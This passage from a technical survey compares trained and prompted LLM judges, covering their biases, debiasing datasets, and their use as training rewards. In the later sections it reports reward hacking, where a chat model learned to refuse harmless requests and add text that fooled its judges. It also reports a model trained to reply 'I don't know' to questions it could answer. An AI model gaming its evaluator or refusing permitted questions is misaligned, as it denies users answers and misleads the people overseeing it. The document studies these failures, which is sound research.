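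Let Δ be the judge's preference for the labelled winner based on its content, in log-odds, and let b be the advantage it gives to the first position. The preference is Δ + b when the winner comes first and Δ − b when it comes second. The total loss on the two copies is

log(1 + exp(−(Δ + b))) + log(1 + exp(−(Δ − b)))

For any Δ, the total loss over both copies is lowest when the position bias b is zero. With Δ = 1, for example, the loss is 0.63 when b = 0 and 0.82 when b = 1. Training on both copies therefore pushes the judge to ignore position.

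A judge trained on both response orders can still show some position bias on new comparisons. Its verdict changes with the order whenever this bias is larger than the difference it detects between the responses, so even a small bias matters when it can barely tell them apart. Auto-J was trained on both orders but still changed its verdict in about one in six test comparisons when the order was swapped.

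Swapping the order of the two responses cannot remove a preference for length, style or language, because these move with the response. If the longer response wins 70% of the original comparisons, it also wins 70% of the swapped copies. Reducing the length bias requires comparisons in which the longer response loses.

### Adding comparisons that counter a bias

Park and colleagues built such comparisons for a dataset called OffsetBias. First they looked at mistakes by six judges, guessed what had misled them, and tested each guess on further examples. They identified six biases:

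- **Length:** preferring the longer response.
- **Concreteness:** trusting a response because it contains citations, numbers or technical terms.
- **Empty reference:** preferring invented content when the user forgot to include the text to work on.
- **Content continuation:** preferring a response that continues the user's text instead of doing the task.
- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside the user's text over an answer to the actual request.
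- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying to what the user asked for.

Park and colleagues then generated 8,504 comparisons in which the worse response was meant to look better. For 3,062 of these, GPT-4 produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version, while the better response, to the original request, usually came from a weaker model. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. They had first asked GPT-4 for responses that exploited a named bias, but found it hard to get the difficulty of the comparisons right.

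They discarded comparisons that both GPT-3.5 and an existing trained judge got right. This filter and a check for responses that were meant to be bad but turned out good removed about 60% of the data they had generated.

To measure the effect of its dataset, OffsetBias trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 ordinary preference items, with and without that dataset. It then tested the models on EvalBiasBench, its own set of 80 handmade comparisons, running each comparison in both orders.

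| Test | Untrained | Ordinary preferences | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial sets | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| EvalBiasBench, overall | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| – Length | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| – Concreteness | 53.6% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| – Empty reference | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| – Content continuation | 79.2% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| – Nested instruction | 41.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
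| – Familiar knowledge | 58.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| MT-Bench, human labels | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 64.9% | 79.5% | 89.0% |

OffsetBias made up only 3% of the combined data but raised every score. Training on ordinary preferences had reduced most biases, including length bias, but made two worse. The judge became more likely to accept an invented summary when the user had forgotten to attach the text, perhaps because the preference data had few examples where the preferred response asked for it. Only 12 to 17 comparisons test for each bias, so the individual scores are rough.

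Both judges were trained on data that included copies of the pairs with the response order swapped, yet OffsetBias raised agreement between verdicts in the two orders by another 9.5 points. This fits the idea that position matters most when a judge can't distinguish the responses by quality. Comparisons that improve this ability can therefore also reduce position bias.

Part of the LLMBar gain comes from training on similar comparisons. Accuracy on GPTInst, which uses altered requests as OffsetBias does, rose from 73.4% to 91.8%, while accuracy on GPTOut rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%. Leaving out the altered requests cut the OffsetBias judge's overall LLMBar accuracy by 14 points but its MT-Bench accuracy by only 0.4 points. Leaving out the comparisons with deliberate faults cut accuracy by three to five points on all three benchmarks, so these comparisons were more widely useful.

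Training data meant to correct a bias can also overcorrect it. GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the bad responses in OffsetBias, so a judge could learn to reject GPT-4's style instead of looking for errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset introduces a bias in the opposite direction and advise against using it alone.

The trained judge shows no clear sign of this problem, since it also improved on MT-Bench and on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. A scalar reward model trained with OffsetBias improved from 41.2% to 82.4% on length but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on familiar knowledge and from 99.4% to 97.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs.

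### Training for consistency

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce several biases at once in *FairJudge*. They chose a sample of JudgeLM's data balanced by topic, difficulty and winner, then varied the order, length, format and reasoning style of the material while keeping its meaning.

The judge is first trained with SFT to apply written criteria. DPO then trains it to prefer verdicts that ignore superficial changes over verdicts influenced by them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its comparisons agree with the scores of the individual responses.

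The last stage addresses inconsistency between a judge's grades and its direct comparisons, which swapping does not test. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 gave one rewritten sentence a 6 and another an 8, but called them a tie when it compared them directly. FairJudge's grades and comparisons agreed in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for its base model.

The evidence that FairJudge is less biased is weaker. Removing the DPO stage, which is meant to reduce bias, lowered agreement with the labels from 71.5% to 68.2% on the researchers' own benchmark and from 76.8% to 75.7% on PandaLM's human-labelled test. But removing either of the other stages lowered agreement by similar or larger amounts, so the drop is not specific to the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues report no direct test of how often the verdict changes when the responses swap places or one becomes longer.

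### Judging across languages

A judge may not handle a language well enough to evaluate answers in it, or it may favor answers in English regardless of their quality. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including the trained judges Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus, for both problems.

One study used 11,478 multiple-choice questions, each in 15 languages, and paired the right answer with a wrong one. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics, which suggests that the judges lacked cultural knowledge as well as language skills.

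To measure a preference for English, they paired an English answer with one in another language and calculated

accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

A judge that scores 80% in the first case and 60% in the second has a preference of 20 percentage points. With English questions, most judges favored the English answer despite a prompt instruction to ignore language. With questions in another language, Aya Expanse, a multilingual chat model, still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus almost always favored the language of the question.

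M-Prometheus was the most accurate open model when everything was in English, but did less well on pairs that mixed languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Prometheus judges trained only on comparisons within a single language. If so, training data in many languages would not fill this gap in coverage unless some comparisons mixed languages. Nobody has tested this by adding mixed pairs to the training data.

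The preference for English seems to be only partly a preference for text that the judge finds predictable. Zhou and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. In the comparisons they plotted for M-Prometheus, perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. Language explained more of the variation even after they allowed for perplexity, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

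### When a judge supplies training rewards

A biased judge does more damage when developers use its verdicts to train another model. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 reinforcement-learning runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5.

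At its normal setting, the judge accepted too many wrong answers, so the model never learned to withhold answers. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, which meant an answer needed a probability above 0.98 of being correct. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer, because it gave it a probability of 0.96.

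Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of 187 new questions about such capitals, all of which it had answered correctly before. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

A few rejections can have this effect because of how the reward works. Suppose the model answers a question with "Rome" six times and "I don't know" twice. The table shows the GRPO advantages, which make a reply more likely if positive and less likely if negative.

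| Judge's verdict on "Rome" | Advantage of "Rome" | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Rejected | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Each rejection thus favors "I don't know", and the model apparently extended this preference to the whole category. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts a judge gave at a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former states when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

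Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

Errors about individual answers carried over to new questions much less than biases of form did. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. In contrast, a grader that rewarded long answers produced a model that gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. For a judge that supplies rewards, a consistent bias may therefore matter more than a larger number of scattered errors.

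The study used prompted judges grading short answers rather than trained judges comparing long ones, and it doesn't show why the prompted judges were less sure about former states. But a gap in a trained judge's data could plausibly have a similar effect, and overall accuracy might not reveal it. Yue and Vance recommend testing the judge before training begins by having it grade answers that are probably correct and counting its rejections for each kind of question. These categories have to be narrow. Themis's list of scenarios would class every question about a capital as a closed question, so even many comparisons in that scenario would not show whether the judge could handle questions about former states.

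## When does a trained judge beat a prompted one?

A trained judge is most likely to beat a prompted one when the labels follow a particular standard that ordinary models don't already apply. When judging depends on knowledge or difficult reasoning, a strong prompted model is usually better.

### The base model and the current models

Anyone testing a trained judge needs to compare it with its own base model, to measure what the training added, and with the best current models, to see whether it is worth using.

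Xu and colleagues published scores for both trained and prompted judges in October 2025. JudgeBench and RJB, another reasoning benchmark, use consistent accuracy, which counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. PPE Correctness consists of questions with checkable answers, and Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on it.

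| Model | Trained as a judge? | JudgeBench | RJB | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-14B | Yes | 46.9% | 43.7% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | Yes | 46.9% | 42.4% | 63.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52.3% | 43.6% | 64.8% | 79.9% |
| FARE-8B | Yes | 55.7% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | No | 59.4% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 89.9% |
| FARE-20B | Yes | 64.3% | 57.1% | 74.4% | 90.5% |
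| gpt-oss-120B | No | 70.3% | 58.3% | 77.8% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 84.9% | 79.6% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model, beat two trained judges, RM-R1-14B and RISE-Judge-32B, the second of which is four times its size. Both judges were trained from older models, so the result suggests that switching to a newer base model can help more than training an old one. It doesn't show that judge training harmed either model.

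FARE-20B beat its base model, gpt-oss-20B, on all four benchmarks. Its lead on JudgeBench was 4.9 points, or 17 of 350 comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-8B from their own prepared version of Qwen3-8B, which scored 48.3% on JudgeBench. FARE-8B gained 7.4 points over that version but only 3.4 over the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and it scored as much as one point lower than the ordinary model on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

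FARE-20B also lost on all four benchmarks to gpt-oss-120B, a larger model from the same family with no judge training. On JudgeBench, training on 2.5 million items closed 45% of the gap between gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and 19% of the gap to GPT-5. The FARE judges beat GPT-5 only on tool use, which their training data covered. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by August 2026, so the gap to the best prompted judges has probably widened.

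### A tuned open model against GPT-5.2

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that fine-tuned open judges outperformed a more recent rival, GPT-5.2. The company sells fine-tuning and access to open models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company made 5,407 training pairs from 1,498 RewardBench 2 examples and tested on 297 other examples from the same benchmark. The result is therefore little evidence of performance on comparisons from other sources.

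| Judge | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 57.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | – |

The tuned gpt-oss-120B was right on 186 test comparisons and GPT-5.2 on 183. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a lead of three comparisons is no evidence that either judge is better. Qwen3-235B also got 186 right without tuning, and tuning made it slightly worse.

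The scoring also put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because it counted ties as errors. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders. GPT-5.2 had 71 ties and chose the wrong response 43 times, while the untuned Qwen3-235B had 48 ties and 63 wrong choices. If a tie earned half a point, GPT-5.2 would score 73.6% and Qwen3-235B 70.7%.

The training data may explain why tuning had so little effect. In Together AI's sample pair, the input is a user's question about flashing lights on a laptop, the preferred output is a correct answer and the rejected output is a wrong one. DPO on such pairs trains a model to write better answers, but it never shows the model two responses side by side or rewards it for a correct verdict. The company expects that a model more likely to write good answers will also prefer them when judging. This is plausible, but it trains judging only indirectly.

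The results on "Focus", the category covering the quality and relevance of responses, cast doubt on the test itself. The four untuned judges averaged only 10%. Together AI attributes this to the category's subjectivity, but coin flips would score 25%, so the judges must often have preferred the response labelled as worse or changed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

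A builder can also use both kinds of judge. Huang and colleagues use a trained judge to evaluate every comparison and GPT-4 to re-evaluate the half on which the trained judge is least confident.

They measure confidence by the average entropy of the judge's output:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v)·log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. Low entropy indicates that the judge is confident. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so Huang and colleagues subtract the untrained base model's entropy from the judge's. A low difference means training made the judge more certain, which suggests the comparison resembles its training data.

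| Judge | SALAD-Bench (safety) | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8% | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 78.9% |
| JudgeLM 7B alone | 82.8% | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 69.7% |
| JudgeLM 7B with GPT-4 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 77.5% |
| Auto-J 13B alone | 72.8% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 69.1% |
| Auto-J 13B with GPT-4 | 93.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 57.7% | 77.2% |

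The combined systems came within two points of GPT-4's average at half the API cost. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given averages of about 74%, halfway between the two judges' scores, so choosing by confidence added about three points. The largest gains were on safety, for which neither judge had much training.

The net saving is less than half, because the builder also has to run the trained judge and its base model on every comparison. The combination saves money only if running those two models costs less than half as much as a GPT-4 call. The combination also gives the wrong answer when the trained judge is confident but wrong. The four tests don't include LLMBar, where trained judges usually chose the more attractive wrong answer, so it is unclear how many of those errors the confidence measure would catch.

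### Does a more accurate judge give better training rewards?

Developers often want a judge so they can train another model with its verdicts. Benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well a judge works for this purpose.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120B as a reference judge. Smaller judges were trained on its grades, which ran from 0 to 9, and then helped to train chat models. The reference judge also graded those chat models in the final test.

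The small judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples. Some learned to give only a grade, while the reasoning judges learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how the reference judge graded the resulting chat models.

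| Small judge | Agreement | Chat models' grades from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, grade only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score didn't predict whether the models trained with it would improve. The judge with the highest agreement, at 89.7, produced models that earned almost the maximum reward from it while their grades from the reference judge fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task better. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the grades its chat models received from the reference judge kept rising.

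The difference arises because agreement is an average over ordinary responses, while training pushes a model toward responses that its judge overrates. A flaw that affects one ordinary response in a thousand barely lowers agreement, but a model can learn to trigger it every time. A similar effect appeared in Yue and Vance's 814 training runs, where a few rejected answers taught a model to refuse a whole category of questions.

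Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the model's high grades were also undeserved. The model consistently refused harmless requests and added text that led both the 4B judge and the reference judge to treat refusing as correct. The 4B judge had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so it may have acquired the same weakness.

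The trick also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a fixed model, this 8B model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Adding a warning about the trick to the reference judge's instructions did not stop the trick from working.

Training had still made the small judges much better at predicting the reference judge's verdicts. In a pairwise version of the experiment, training raised an 8B reasoning judge's accuracy from 85.0% to 94.8%, and that of a version without reasoning from 79.8% to 90.0%. Rewards from an untrained Qwen3 reasoning judge improved the chat models very little. Training can therefore make a judge match one evaluator closely, but that judge may be no harder to fool.

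### When less accurate verdicts gave better rewards

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues found another gap between accuracy and usefulness. They used only prompted judges, but the problem applies to trained judges too.

Each judge checked responses to medical or scientific questions against written criteria. In one format it marked a criterion true or false, and in the other it rated the response from 0 to 10 on that criterion. The researchers used these judgments as rewards to train two small chat models, and gpt-oss-120B graded those models on four test sets.

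Ratings produced the better chat model in 10 of 16 cases, which could easily be chance. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20B, ratings produced the better chat model in 7 of 8 cases, even though they made that judge's verdicts less accurate in every setting where the researchers measured accuracy.

The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. Suppose eight responses to a question all meet three of five equally weighted criteria. True-or-false marks give every response a reward of 0.6, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Ratings can distinguish a response that barely meets a criterion from one that meets it fully, which provides a signal even if some ratings are wrong.

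A prompted judge can also be useful without further training. When judges picked the best of four responses, their choice scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single response. With 40 responses, the average gain was 17.2 points. However, the judges had the same criteria as the final grader, an advantage that judges of open-ended requests rarely have.

### A field where strong prompted judges fail

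The best prompted judges are still weak at some kinds of expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final 92 comparisons are those where a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

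Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest at other tasks.

Even Fable 5's result is uncertain, because it comes from only 92 comparisons. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would still have been a 40% to 50% chance that at least one reached 60%. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

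Together, those scores imply that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that standard anyway. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the prompt helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. None of the five models in the main comparison scored above 66% with any combination of instructions and examples.

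The human judgments used as the standard also have limits. Before the discussion, researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Suppose that they share one standard and make independent errors. Two people who each apply it correctly with probability q agree with probability

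q² + (1 − q)²

so 53% agreement means that each label is right about 62% of the time and carries 0.04 bits of information. At 77% agreement, a label is right about 87% of the time and carries 0.43 bits. On this simple model, the discussion and filtering made each remaining label about ten times as informative, which would matter at least as much for training a judge as for testing one.

Baig and colleagues did not train a judge on their data, but training has worked on a similar task. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Prompted judges agreed only weakly with the ratings, and giving them related literature or telling them to act as a scientist helped little. A 14B reward model trained on the ratings beat leading models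 by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as much as human peer reviewers do.

The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, and a model trained on this fairly small dataset beat much larger general models. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, so the model may have learned that preference along with their expertise.

### Choosing between them

Training a judge saves money only at high volume. Suppose a comparison has 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At Together AI's listed prices, GPT-5.2 would cost about $0.0077 per comparison and gpt-oss-120B about $0.0005. If a builder bought 3,000 human labels to train gpt-oss-120B, the savings would cover the labels after about 415,000 comparisons if each label cost $1, or 4.2 million if each cost $10. An untrained gpt-oss-120B offers the same savings immediately, so the labels are worth buying only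 if the untrained model isn't accurate enough.

Privacy and the need for a model version that doesn't change are reasons to run an open model on one's own hardware, whether or not it has been trained to judge. In 2023, open chat models were poor judges, so using one as a judge usually meant training it. Today, a builder can first give written criteria to an open model that hasn't been trained to judge and test how well it does.

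The strongest reason to train a judge is to match a local standard. A publisher's editors may recognize its house style more easily than they can describe it, or a support team may value brevity more than most users do. If past decisions follow such a standard consistently, a judge trained on them can learn what a prompt would leave out. Having a second person relabel a sample of those decisions shows whether the standard is consistent enough to learn.

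Training is a poor way to make up for knowledge the small model lacks. Labels can mark its errors on proofs or diagnoses, but a few thousand of them can't teach it mathematics or medicine. A larger prompted model is the better choice for such comparisons. If cost or privacy rules that out, giving the small judge a reference answer may help more than adding labels.
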